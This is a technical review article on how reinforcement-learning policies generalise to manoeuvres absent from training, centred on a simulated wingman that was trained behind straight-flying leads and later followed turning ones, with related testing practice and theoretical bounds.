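# Generalisation of reinforcement-learning policies to manoeuvres not seen in training

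## What makes a manoeuvre new to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, generalisation is how well a trained control program performs in situations that its training left out. This is harder to assess when the program has to respond to another agent, such as a lead aircraft, the car in front or an opponent in a game, because that agent will eventually do something that never happened in training. For instance, a lead aircraft may turn when every training flight was straight. How well the wingman's program copes depends partly on what exactly is new about the turn.

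### Reinforcement learning and the other agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation (for a wingman, perhaps the distance and bearing to its assigned position) and chooses an action (a course and a speed). The simulator then advances one step and returns a reward, a single number that is higher when the wingman is closer to its assigned position. An episode is one run, from the starting positions to the reset. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. The training algorithm keeps adjusting the policy so that it collects more reward.

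Most algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply each by a power of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and one step per second, a reward ten seconds away has about 60 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away has about 5 per cent. Training with this discount factor therefore gives almost no weight to preparing for a turn a minute ahead.

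Nothing in this scheme reserves a place for a second agent. Whatever lies outside the policy is environment, and the lead aircraft lies outside it. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one can model other players mathematically as part of the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state of the world from the present state and the policy's action. Write T for the physics, b for the other agent's action and μ for the other agent's own policy. The dynamics that the first policy faces are then

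P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Replacing μ with another policy changes P, even though the physics stays the same. Suppose a car policy follows 20 metres behind another car. If the cars in training almost never braked hard, keeping that gap earned the most reward. Behind a driver who brakes hard every twenty seconds, the policy should drop back, even if the gap and speeds are the same as in training. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) states that in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the same action in the same observed state can lead to different rewards and next states once the other agents change their strategies.

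### Three ways of being new

The training distribution is the range of situations the policy met in training and how often it met them. Anything outside that range is out of distribution. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, object that this label alone does not specify what changed, and that a claim of robustness should specify the change it refers to. Changes in another agent's behaviour need to be separated into three cases.

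A manoeuvre can be new because it produces observations outside the range the policy saw in training. For example, the lead aircraft might have flown at 200 to 400 metres per second in training and now fly at 450. The network still produces an action, but training never used reward to correct its output at that speed. This kind of novelty is the easiest to detect, because checking each input against its training range will reveal it. It may also be harmless. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that expects missiles to reach at most 50 kilometres and encounters one that reaches 51, which is technically new but probably only a nuisance.

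A manoeuvre can be new to a policy because it presents familiar observations in an unfamiliar sequence. Suppose a wingman observes only the course and speed of its assigned position, and the bearing and distance to that position. If training covered straight flights on every heading, a single observation from the middle of a gentle turn looks much like one from some straight flight. Only the steady change of course from one second to the next is new. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that roughly fits, a Norwegian wingman that was trained behind a straight-flying lead and mostly kept formation when the lead turned.

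Whether a manoeuvre is new to a policy depends largely on the choice of inputs. If the designers had added the lead's rate of turn, that input would have been zero throughout training, and the same manoeuvre would have produced observations outside the trained range.

Novelty is also easy to miss when it lies in the sequence of steps rather than in any single step. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built test environments in which the noise at each step depended on the noise at earlier steps. Leading detectors, which score one step at a time, failed to identify these anomalies. A detector that extracted features from the whole series of observations found them reliably.

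A manoeuvre can be new because the opponent responds in an unfamiliar way. Suppose every training opponent broke away when the policy's aircraft closed in, but a new one slows down, so that the policy's aircraft overshoots and ends up in front. The two kinds of opponent may look exactly alike until the policy's aircraft closes in, because the difference is in how they respond to that action. Chadwick and colleagues place such cases well above changes of equipment in an eight-level hierarchy of novelty. In their running example, an AI-controlled fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers. In their scheme, a launcher with a longer range is a new kind of agent, and one that can drive around has a new action. If it drives towards the jet, that is a new interaction. If its task changes from guarding the store to destroying the jet, the goal is new.

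These categories overlap, because an unfamiliar response can soon push a policy into observations it has never had. They also differ from the scheme of Wibowo and colleagues, who look only at the rule that generates events. In their example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule produce ever-changing observations but no shift. The dynamics shift if the obstacles instead move at random or two cells at a time. Under that definition, a turning leader and an opponent with new reactions would both count as changed dynamics. The two are still worth keeping apart, because a tester can script a turn but cannot script a reaction in the same way.

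### Why responses are the hardest to test

A tester can produce unfamiliar observations by editing a recording. The tester can produce an unfamiliar sequence by fixing the leader's path in advance and using the same path to test any number of policies. Neither method works for an unfamiliar response, because the policy's actions help determine what it encounters next.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) insert corrupted observations into stored runs but test faults in actions and dynamics in live runs, on the ground that editing a recording would misrepresent these faults. The task was landing a simulated spacecraft, with no second agent. Several of the eight detectors caught corrupted observations with high accuracy, but changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect.

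The same problem arises more sharply in the theory of repeated games. Regret, the usual measure of how well a player learned, compares the player's result with that of the best alternative against the moves the opponent actually made. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) objects that an opponent who reacts would have made other moves. For example, if a policy in a pursuit turned left every time and the opponent copied it, turning right would have shaken the opponent off according to the recorded moves, but a live opponent would have copied that too. The paper proposes policy regret, which compares the player's result with what an alternative would have achieved against the opponent's reactions to that alternative.

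Driving research constantly faces this problem because recorded traffic is plentiful and realistic. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a non-reactive simulator, in which the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths whatever the trained car does. The simulator is non-reactive because the reward measures distance from the recorded expert driver's path, which stops being a sensible reference once the other cars react to something the expert never did.

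Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how replaying recorded traffic affects test results. They ran four driving networks, which had learned from recorded driving and not by reinforcement, through 656 paired episodes. In one version the other cars replayed their recordings, and in the other they braked when something blocked their way. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault occurred in 195 episodes with replay and 9 with reactive traffic. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, typically with a recorded car driving into a tested car that had slowed down. Collisions that were the tested car's fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that chance could produce. Replay therefore roughly preserved the count of the networks' own errors but added a larger number of collisions that were artefacts of the test.

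Reactive traffic replaces one difficulty with another, because someone has to specify how the traffic reacts. Li and colleagues did not test whether the reactions they used match real driving. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how realistically simulated traffic reacts, describes existing evaluation of this as insufficient.

There are also far more possible rules for reacting than possible paths. In a ten-step encounter where each side goes left or right at each step, a scripted opponent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. An opponent that sees the policy's earlier moves needs a response to each of the 1,023 possible histories of those moves, which gives 2¹⁰²³ possible rules. Against one deterministic policy from one starting position, each rule produces one of the 1,024 paths, so scripts would in principle be enough to reproduce every encounter. If the starting position varies, the encounter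 includes some randomness or the policy is retrained, the same rule can produce a different path.

### Frozen policies and policies that adjust

Most evidence on generalisation comes from zero-shot tests, in which the policy's weights stay fixed and it gets no further training in the new situation. A policy with fixed weights can still change its behaviour if it has memory. A memoryless policy chooses actions from the current observation alone, so it always treats the same observation in the same way, whereas a recurrent policy also draws on earlier observations and can respond differently once an encounter develops unexpectedly. Wibowo and colleagues count this as adaptation, even though the weights do not change.

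In an experiment from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021), a policy had to name the item of clothing in a picture. If it answered wrongly, it lost one point and saw the same picture again. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it got a new picture wrong, it kept repeating the same wrong answer. One variant guessed at random after a first mistake, and another worked through the remaining labels by elimination. Both did as well as the standard algorithm on the training pictures and better on new ones. Training does not teach a policy to try a second answer, because the optimal policy for the training pictures never needs one.

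A memoryless wingman policy that lags behind its leader in a steady turn has a similar problem, because its input does not show that its last correction was too small. A recurrent policy could retain that information, but if it trained only behind leaders flying straight, it may never have had a reason to learn to use it.

### Leaders, opponents and partners

The other agent's goal matters as much as how it moves. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games (2018)* distinguishes an oblivious setting, where the other side does not react to the player, from an adaptive one, where it does and may try to disrupt the player. A lead aircraft on a set route is close to the oblivious case. It may turn sharply, but not because the wingman is badly placed to follow, so a scripted path is a fair test.

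An opponent looks for whatever the policy does badly. The policy's average result against a handful of opponents is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against the next one, who may find a reply that always works. Exploitability measures this risk as how much worse the policy does against the best possible reply than optimal play would.

A policy can fail with unfamiliar partners even when they mean it no harm. If one pilot has learned to pass on the left and another on the right, they will collide when they meet head-on, although each flies competently with its own training partners. *Melting Pot 2.0 (2022)*, a test suite for groups of agents, calls the ability to cope with unfamiliar individuals social generalisation, and tests it by mixing the trained agents with strangers. Road traffic falls somewhere between these cases, because other drivers react, mostly to avoid a crash.

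### Scores, gaps and baselines

A high score in familiar situations shows that training worked. It leaves open which of several possible rules the policy learned, and rules that agree on straight flights can part company in a turn, as the three clothing policies did on new pictures. The generalisation gap puts a number on the loss: performance in familiar test situations minus performance in unfamiliar ones. (Kirk and colleagues subtract the test score from the score in the training situations themselves.) Two invented wingmen show how it works:

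- Policy A keeps formation in 95% of straight flights and 60% of turning flights: gap = 35 points.
- Policy B keeps formation in 50% of straight flights and 48% of turning flights: gap = 2 points.

Gaps measured in practice can be larger. *Beyond Static Evaluation (2026)* reports on game strategies that language models wrote and revised, rather than on reinforcement-learning policies. One method's strategies won 78.0 per cent of games against the five opponents used in development and 34.2 per cent against five held-out ones, a gap of almost 44 percentage points.

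The gap alone is a poor guide to performance. Policy B has a much smaller gap but is still the worse wingman in a turn. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. In a driving benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed, a mild change of weather and lighting reduced return from its training level by about 17 per cent for the method DrQ and about 37 per cent for PIE-G, yet PIE-G still scored 57 to DrQ's 32.

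Policy A's 60 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparison on the same turns. The natural comparison is a conventional controller, a rule that an engineer writes by hand, such as steering towards the assigned position in proportion to the distance from it. If that controller keeps formation in 90 per cent of the turning flights, policy A has generalised badly, but if it manages only 40 per cent, the turns are hard and policy A is doing well. A second policy, trained on turns from the start, would help to show how much of policy A's remaining shortfall comes from not training on them.

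## The wingman that followed turns it had not been trained on

At the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Strand and colleagues trained a simulated wingman to follow a lead aircraft that always flew straight, and later watched it follow one that turned. They had built a system called LEAD to train better computer-controlled aircraft for pilots to fly with and against in training simulators. Existing ones often behave so predictably that trainees learn to exploit them. Formation flight was LEAD's first demonstration, and the group had not set out to study generalisation. The paper covers the turns in two sentences of the results and one of the conclusion.

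### The task

The wingman had to reach and hold a formation point, a position at a set distance and angle from the lead. Both aircraft stayed at 5,000 metres, so the problem was two-dimensional. The policy's inputs were the course and speed of the formation point, and the bearing and distance from the wingman to it. Its outputs were a desired course and a desired speed of 100 to 500 metres per second. An autopilot in the simulator converted these into accelerations and rates of turn, so the policy had to learn which course and speed to choose, but not how to fly a turn.

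The reward at each step depended only on the distance d to the formation point, in metres:

r = exp(−5 × 10⁻⁷ · d²)

The reward is 1 at the point itself, 0.61 one kilometre away and 0.01 at three kilometres. It never quite reaches zero, so a distant wingman still earns slightly more by moving closer.

A training episode lasted up to 360 simulated seconds. Both aircraft started from random positions, and the lead kept a constant course and speed, between 200 and 400 metres per second, until the reset. The formation point stayed fixed relative to the lead. The random starts gave the policy plenty of practice at closing in from different sides and distances, which probably helped it later when the lead turned.

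### How PPO trained the policy

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It trains two neural networks side by side. The policy network here was very small, with four inputs, 64 hidden nodes and two outputs, or about 450 adjustable weights. The value network had the same shape but a single output, an estimate of the discounted reward still to come from the present state. Training repeats four steps:

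1. The current policy flies for 2,048 steps of one second each. The algorithm draws each action at random from a bell curve around the network's output, so it keeps trying slightly different courses and speeds.
2. The algorithm works out an advantage A for each action, meaning how much better things went than the value network predicted. In the simplest version, A = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the prediction before the action and V(s′) the one after it. Suppose the prediction was 10, the reward was 0.8 and the next prediction was 10.2. With the wingman's discount factor γ of 0.9467, the advantage is about +0.46, so the action was better than expected.
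3. The algorithm adjusts the policy network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. It does this in batches of 64 samples and goes through the whole set 47 times, which makes 1,504 small adjustments.
4. It discards the samples, and the adjusted policy flies the next 2,048 steps.

Making 1,504 adjustments from about half an hour of flight could easily push the policy much too far. PPO limits this by looking at the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the adjusted policy and its probability under the policy that flew. It maximises the average of

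min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the stated limits with the nearest limit. The wingman's ε was 0.1359. Once a good action had become 13.6 per cent more probable, there was nothing to gain from making it more probable still. The minimum makes this limit one-sided: if the adjustments have made a good action less probable, the loss counts in full and pulls the policy back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored PPO on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. It averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without the limit.

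The full objective also penalises errors by the value network and adds a small bonus for varied actions. None of its terms refers to turns, and every sample came from a flight behind a straight-flying lead, so any ability the wingman had in turns was a by-product.

### Results on straight flights

For roughly the first 250 updates, or 140 simulated hours, the wingman received almost no reward. Its reward then climbed until about update 2,200, after 1,290 simulated hours of flight, which took 4 hours 18 minutes to compute. Training continued to update 5,664 without further improvement.

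Strand and colleagues then froze the policy and ran 9,000 test episodes of 600 seconds each, apparently with the lead flying straight as before. The wingman came within 250 metres of the formation point in 7,597 of them, or 84 per cent. These episodes counted as successes even if the wingman later drifted away.

The 1,403 misses are also hard to interpret. The wingman's top speed was 500 metres per second, so it could close on the fastest leads by at most 100 metres per second, or 60 kilometres in an episode. The group found that the starting distance strongly predicted the time needed, but did not separate wingmen that ran out of time from wingmen that flew badly.

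The 250-metre criterion is too loose to show whether the policy could fly precisely. Training also did little to encourage precision, because the reward is already 0.97 at 250 metres and closing the remaining distance raises it by only about 3 per cent.

These figures come from one training run. About half of the runs produced a similar wingman, and in the rest it seemingly learned nothing. The group suggests chance differences in the initial weights, starting positions and choice of actions as possible causes. The choice of training settings may also have contributed. An automatic search compared 200 combinations of settings, apparently on runs of 30,000 steps each, but the successful run received almost no reward in its first 500,000 steps. The search may therefore have had little basis for telling good settings from bad.

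### What the group saw in the turns

Strand and colleagues report that in tests where the lead made several turns, the wingman "could maintain formation most of the time". They call this assessment qualitative. They do not give the number of flights, the turn rates or the formation distances, and they do not define what counted as maintaining formation. They also report no results for any other controller on the same turns.

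In a separate check, the researchers moved the formation point by hand during a simulation and watched the wingman on a display. This was also new to the policy, because the point had stayed fixed relative to the lead throughout each training episode. They concluded that the wingman adapted quickly.

One clear example is enough to show that a policy trained only behind straight-flying leads can follow a turning one, but not how often this works or whether the other successful training runs would have produced wingmen with the same ability. The phrase "most of the time" also implies that the wingman sometimes lost formation, and there is no record of which turns caused this. This evidence is reasonable for a paper meant to demonstrate a training system, but it is a weak basis for a general claim about unfamiliar manoeuvres.

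### Why it may have worked

The group offers no explanation, but the policy's design suggests one. The policy has no memory, and its input at any one moment of a gentle turn is much like its input in straight flight. At each moment it therefore responds as it would to a lead holding its present course. If it updates its response often enough, these straight-flight responses add up to a turn.

An invented example shows how well this could work. A lead flying at 300 metres per second turns 3 degrees per second, completing a circle in two minutes. In one second, a formation point right beside the lead moves about 8 metres off its previous straight line. A wingman that flew straight on for ten seconds would be about 780 metres out of place, or about 970 metres if the point were a kilometre to the outside of the turn. But the policy chose a new action every second in training and every tenth of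 a second in testing, so it never had to rely on an outdated straight line for long. The shorter interval was also a change from training, and it probably made turns easier to follow.

A turn also changes the speed of the formation point, because the point swings round with the lead. For a point level with the lead and x metres to the outside, the speed is

v + ωx

where v is the lead's speed and ω is the turn rate in radians per second (3 degrees is 0.0524 radians). With the same lead as before:

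| Position of the formation point | Its speed in the turn | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m to the inside | 248 m/s | within the trained range |
| Right beside the lead | 300 m/s | within the trained range |
| 1,000 m to the outside | 352 m/s | within the trained range |
| 1,910 m to the outside | 400 m/s | at the upper limit |
| 3,820 m to the outside | 500 m/s | above the limit, and equal to the wingman's own top speed |

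In this example, a wingman assigned to a point within 1,910 metres of the lead encounters only speeds it saw in training. Further out, the turn produces observations outside the trained range. Beyond 3,820 metres no policy could keep up, so losing formation there would not be evidence about generalisation. The margin shrinks if the lead is faster. At 380 metres per second, a point only 400 metres to the outside moves at 401 metres per second.

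All this assumes that the speed input included the point's extra speed in a turn. Strand and colleagues give no formula for the input and write only that the point moves according to the lead aircraft. In straight flight the point and the lead have the same speed, so the simulator could have used the lead's speed as the input without affecting training. In a turn, however, the policy would then have received 300 metres per second for a point moving at 352, and the wingman would have fallen behind until the growing distance made the policy command more speed.

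The wingman may settle into a constant position error even when each moment of the turn resembles one from training. Suppose the aircraft takes two seconds to reach the course the policy commands, and the policy adds one degree of correction for every 50 metres of sideways error. In a steady turn of 3 degrees per second, the wingman's course lags by 6 degrees. The correction cancels this lag only when the wingman is 300 metres outside its position, and it stays there until the turn ends. This would probably look like formation flight on a map display, but it fails the 250-metre criterion. For some conventional controllers, engineers can prove a bound on the following error.

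The simulator probably helped as well. It leaves out gravity and air pressure, and represents the aircraft's limits as caps on acceleration and turn rate. The turn in the example requires a sideways acceleration of about 1.6 g. A real aircraft has to bank to do this, and the extra drag may slow it down just when a wingman on the outside of the turn needs to speed up. The group writes that the flight model still needed proper validation.

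An experiment with simulated ground robots suggests that a follower might fail when a new manoeuvre contains situations unlike those in its training. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Leader-Follower Formation Control and Obstacle Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a follower behind a leader that drove in a circle. The follower could also track a leader driving in larger and smaller circles or an ellipse, but not in a square. They attribute the failure to too little exploration of the environment during training. When they trained a follower on the square, it learned to follow a straight edge in fewer than 10 episodes but took around 50 to learn the right-angled corner. Followers trained behind a randomly moving leader handled both squares and circles.

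One interpretation is that an ellipse curves much like a circle, but at varying rates, while a corner requires a sudden change of direction that a circle never does. If the same holds for the wingman, it should do well in gentle turns and worst just after the lead abruptly begins a hard turn.

### From a remark to a measurement

A proper test would have taken little extra work. The 9,000 test episodes came to as much as 1,500 hours of simulated flight, and the simulator could have run a similar number with scripted turns. The lead could turn at fixed rates from 0 to, say, 6 degrees per second, in both directions and with formation points on either side. The test would measure the share of time the wingman spends within 250 metres after first arriving, the share within a stricter 50 metres, and the largest error in each turn. The flights at 0 degrees per second would provide the baseline on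 familiar manoeuvres needed to calculate the generalisation gap.

Recording the four inputs during these flights would also test the explanation by familiar moments. If that explanation is right, the error should grow steadily with the turn rate, and perhaps jump where the speed of the formation point leaves the range of 200 to 400 metres per second. Turns through north should be counted separately, because the policy receives the course as a single number from 0 to 360 degrees. When the lead turns from 359 degrees to 1 degree, the input jumps from one end of its range to the other. This never happened within a training episode, because the lead's course was constant.

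The number of flights matters too. If the wingman had held formation in all of 10 turning flights, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). With no failures in 300 flights, that limit would be 1 per cent.

Other controllers would have to fly the same turns to show how hard those turns were. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) tested three interceptor flight control systems in simulation against two target manoeuvres that had not been used to optimise them. All three had difficulty with the vertical S, in which the target's acceleration switches from one extreme to the other at regular intervals. This suggests that the manoeuvre itself was hard. *Learning to Fly* (2026) likewise compares a drone policy trained only on static targets with conventional controllers.

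A tester would also need several trained wingmen, because runs that look alike in training can differ widely afterwards. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), two runs of one method on a goal-reaching task had success rates of 39 and 40 per cent during training, but 67 and 43 per cent in evaluation. Even three runs may be too few. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the average uncertainty interval narrowed from about 90 per cent with two runs to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to give very similar results, but the results of the next 17 were inconsistent with them.

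The group does not appear to have published such a test since. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, list the wingman among 24 studies but add nothing about the turns. They observe that most of the studies randomise starting positions or speeds, and that nobody can predict every condition that may arise in pilot training. Most of the policies they cover act on the current state alone, as the wingman's did. One of the exceptions performed substantially better with added memory, especially when it could observe only part of the situation. Strand, Gorton and Bråthen (2025), in *Modeling Air Combat Behavior for Simulation-Based Pilot Training*, still consider it an open challenge to ensure that such policies reliably learn tactical manoeuvres in diverse scenarios.

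## What theory guarantees about unfamiliar behaviour

Strand and colleagues could learn how their wingman behaved in turns only by watching it fly them. A theorem could in principle establish this beforehand, even for turns that nobody thought to test. Several such results exist, and each depends on an assumption about the other agent: that it behaves almost as it did in training, that it comes from the same source as the training examples, that its objective is directly opposed to the policy's, or that its acceleration is limited.

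### When the other agent changes only slightly

Suppose a driver who used to brake in 10 per cent of cases now brakes in 13 per cent and otherwise keeps going. The total variation between the old and new behaviour is 0.03, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. Let δ be the largest total variation in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the wingman's did, the policy's expected discounted return changes by at most

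δ / (1 − γ)²

To derive this, let D be the largest change in return from any starting state. Three things contribute to it:

1. The other agent's action affects the immediate reward. Rewards span a range of 1, so the expected reward changes by at most δ.
2. The action also affects the next state. The return from there on is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so a shift of δ in the probabilities of the next states changes the return by at most γδ/(1 − γ).
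3. The other agent keeps to its new behaviour afterwards. That changes the remaining return by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD.

Together these give D ≤ δ + γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the bound.

The derivation treats the other agent as part of the environment by averaging over its actions. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that this leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, provided the other agent follows a fixed rule during the episode and responds only to the current state. If the other agent has a memory, the state has to include that memory.

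At the wingman's discount factor of γ = 0.9467, the largest possible return is 18.8. A shift of 1 per cent can change the return by at most 3.5, or 19 per cent of that maximum. Once the shift reaches 1 − γ, or 5.3 per cent, the bound equals the maximum return and is therefore uninformative.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard bound is too pessimistic, because it lets the same probability go astray again at every step. They track the chance that the old and new runs are still identical. In each step the two versions of the other agent can act alike with probability at least 1 − δ, so the runs agree for t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Counting everything after the first disagreement as lost gives a bound of

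δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ))

With a shift of 5.3 per cent, the wingman could now lose at most 51 per cent of the maximum return. Lobel and Parr also construct an example that reaches their bound exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. In the example, the altered environment has a small chance at each step of putting the policy in a state that gives no further reward. A wingman that can recover from a mistake should lose much less.

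These bounds compare one policy in two environments. Lobel and Parr add that a policy optimal with the old agent falls short of the best policy for the new agent by at most twice the bound.

None of this helps when a lead aircraft that flew straight in every training episode now turns. In the states where it turns, the probability of turning has gone from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 and the return could change by its full amount. Total variation also does not depend on the size of a manoeuvre. A turn of 0.1 degrees per second counts as being as far from straight flight as a turn of 6 degrees per second.

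A version of the bound in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the worst state with an average over the states the policy visits. If the lead turns for 1 per cent of the time, counting early steps more heavily, the wingman can lose at most 36 per cent of the maximum return. The bound is uninformative if the lead turns for more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

Longer encounters and additional agents weaken the guarantees further. Malenfant calculates that the probability of any event shifts by at most δ times the number of steps. If δ is 0.1 per cent, the chance of losing formation over a 360-step flight could change by up to 36 percentage points. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) gives a bound that multiplies the sum of all the players' changes by twice the square of the number of steps, so the permitted loss can be large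 even when many drivers each change only slightly.

### Unfamiliar situations as hidden information

A different approach treats each version of the other agent as one member of a family. Kirk and colleagues model such a family as a contextual decision process. A context is drawn before each episode and stays fixed until the reset. It determines the starting states, the dynamics, the rewards and what the policy can observe. The context might be the lead's flight plan or the opponent's entire policy. The policy is trained on one set of contexts and tested on another.

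Kirk and colleagues consider it almost certainly impossible to prove a performance guarantee from this structure alone. A new context could reward exactly the actions that every training context punished. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise cites a proof that, for some families of contexts, no method can find the best policy for each new context without further experience.

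Guarantees usually also assume that training and test contexts are drawn at random from the same source. If a frozen policy is tested on 200 new flights, drawn independently from that source and each scored between 0 and 1, its average score in those flights lies within 0.1 of its true average with 95 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. This guarantee holds for any network and training method, but only for flights from that source. It does not cover manoeuvres that the source never produces, or an opponent who chooses manoeuvres after studying the policy.

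Another approach assumes that small changes in context have small effects. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses linear approximations of the dynamics and rewards around a training context to generate training data for nearby contexts. This suits a small increase in the lead aircraft's speed better than a change in which the lead starts to react to the wingman.

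Even when training and test situations come from the same source, training for the highest score can produce the wrong kind of policy. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or use a map, which always works if the robot reads it correctly. In training it can learn every map perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5 per cent of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

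The map contains all the information the robot needs, but after limited training the robot cannot extract it. Ghosh and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as a problem with hidden information. In this hypothetical problem, each episode begins with a random draw from all the worlds consistent with the training data, and the policy is not told which world it is in. If the probabilities of the draw are right, a policy's average score in the hypothetical problem equals its expected score in the test. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that the draw represents ignorance about a single real world, not an actual mixture of worlds.

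Suppose a policy controls a pursuer facing an unfamiliar opponent. The training evidence leaves an 80 per cent chance that the opponent always dodges left and a 20 per cent chance that it always dodges right. The pursuer makes repeated passes until it guesses correctly, and it loses one point for each failed pass.

- A pursuer that always guesses left loses nothing in four cases out of five, but in the fifth it never succeeds.
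- A pursuer without memory can guess at random on each pass. If it guesses left 80 per cent of the time, it loses 1 point on average. The best choice is to guess in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, as Ghosh and colleagues derive for their clothing task. This means left two times in three, for an average loss of 0.8.
- A pursuer with memory guesses left first and switches if that fails. It loses only 0.2 points on average.

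The best policy may even choose an action that would be wrong in every possible world, because the action reveals which world is the real one. Looking through the windows is one such action, since a robot that knew the zoo would never need to do it. Adding randomness to a policy without considering what is uncertain can fail badly.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that some problems require memory. Suppose two hidden versions of the world call for different actions in the same state, and every reasonably good policy passes through that state. A policy that does nearly as well as possible in both versions must then have a memory that differs between them. For example, take a state that every policy within 2 points of the best reaches after ten steps, and let the wrong action there cost 4 points. At the wingman's discount factor, a policy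 without memory must fall at least 1.2 points short of the best in one of the two versions:

½ × 0.9467¹⁰ × 4 ≈ 1.2

No such conflict arises if the same action is good enough in both versions. According to *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), one memoryless policy can serve contexts that differ slightly in mass or friction, but not contexts in which the same action has opposite effects. A wingman whose straight-flight responses add up to a gentle turn is probably closer to the first case, while two opponents that look identical and dodge in opposite directions are an example of the second.

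### What a network does outside its training data

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, quantify how poorly noisy training data distinguish between rules that differ outside the training range. If two rules typically differ by 1 per cent of the noise level inside that range, no statistical test on 100 observations can guarantee identifying the right one more than 52 per cent of the time, even though the rules may diverge without limit outside it. Observations from just beyond the edge of the range are much more informative if the rules separate there, which supports including a few gentle turns in training.

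In practice, the network's design and training method decide how the learned rule continues beyond the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network soon follows a straight line outside the training data, in any direction away from the origin. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In experiments with ordinary ReLU networks, straight lines also fitted the outputs almost perfectly, so the networks failed to continue curves such as quadratics and cosines.

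Neural networks can extrapolate a linear relationship correctly, but only if the training data cover every direction in the input space. In experiments, errors were much larger when one input had stayed constant throughout training. If the wingman received the lead's rate of turn as an input, it would always be zero on straight flights, and training would leave the weights attached to it at their random starting values. Those values would affect the wingman's response once the lead turned.

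*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the theorem of Xu and colleagues does not automatically carry over to smoother units. The measured output of a network of GELU units, a common smooth type, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that very wide networks of a standard kind can, for some training sets, produce outputs that grow without limit far from the data. Adding one layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, keeps the expected output bounded everywhere. A bounded output may still be wrong, just as a speed command within the wingman's fixed limits can lead it away from its position.

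When a network takes many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, its output often drifts towards a constant as those inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this across eight datasets, though there were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. The constant was usually close to the best answer the network could give without using the input. Kang and colleagues suggest training the network so that this default is cautious, for instance by rewarding a classifier for abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. For a car, however, the average of all training actions might be to drive on at a steady speed, which is a poor response to an unfamiliar obstacle.

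A better choice of inputs can turn an unfamiliar case into a familiar one. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to reproduce one full cycle of a sine wave. Its error was 0.3 per cent within that cycle and 156 per cent in the next. When they supplied the sine and cosine of the input instead of the raw number, the error in the next cycle was also 0.3 per cent, because the network now received the same inputs in both cycles. Encoding the wingman's course in the same way would remove the jump from 360 degrees to 0 at north.

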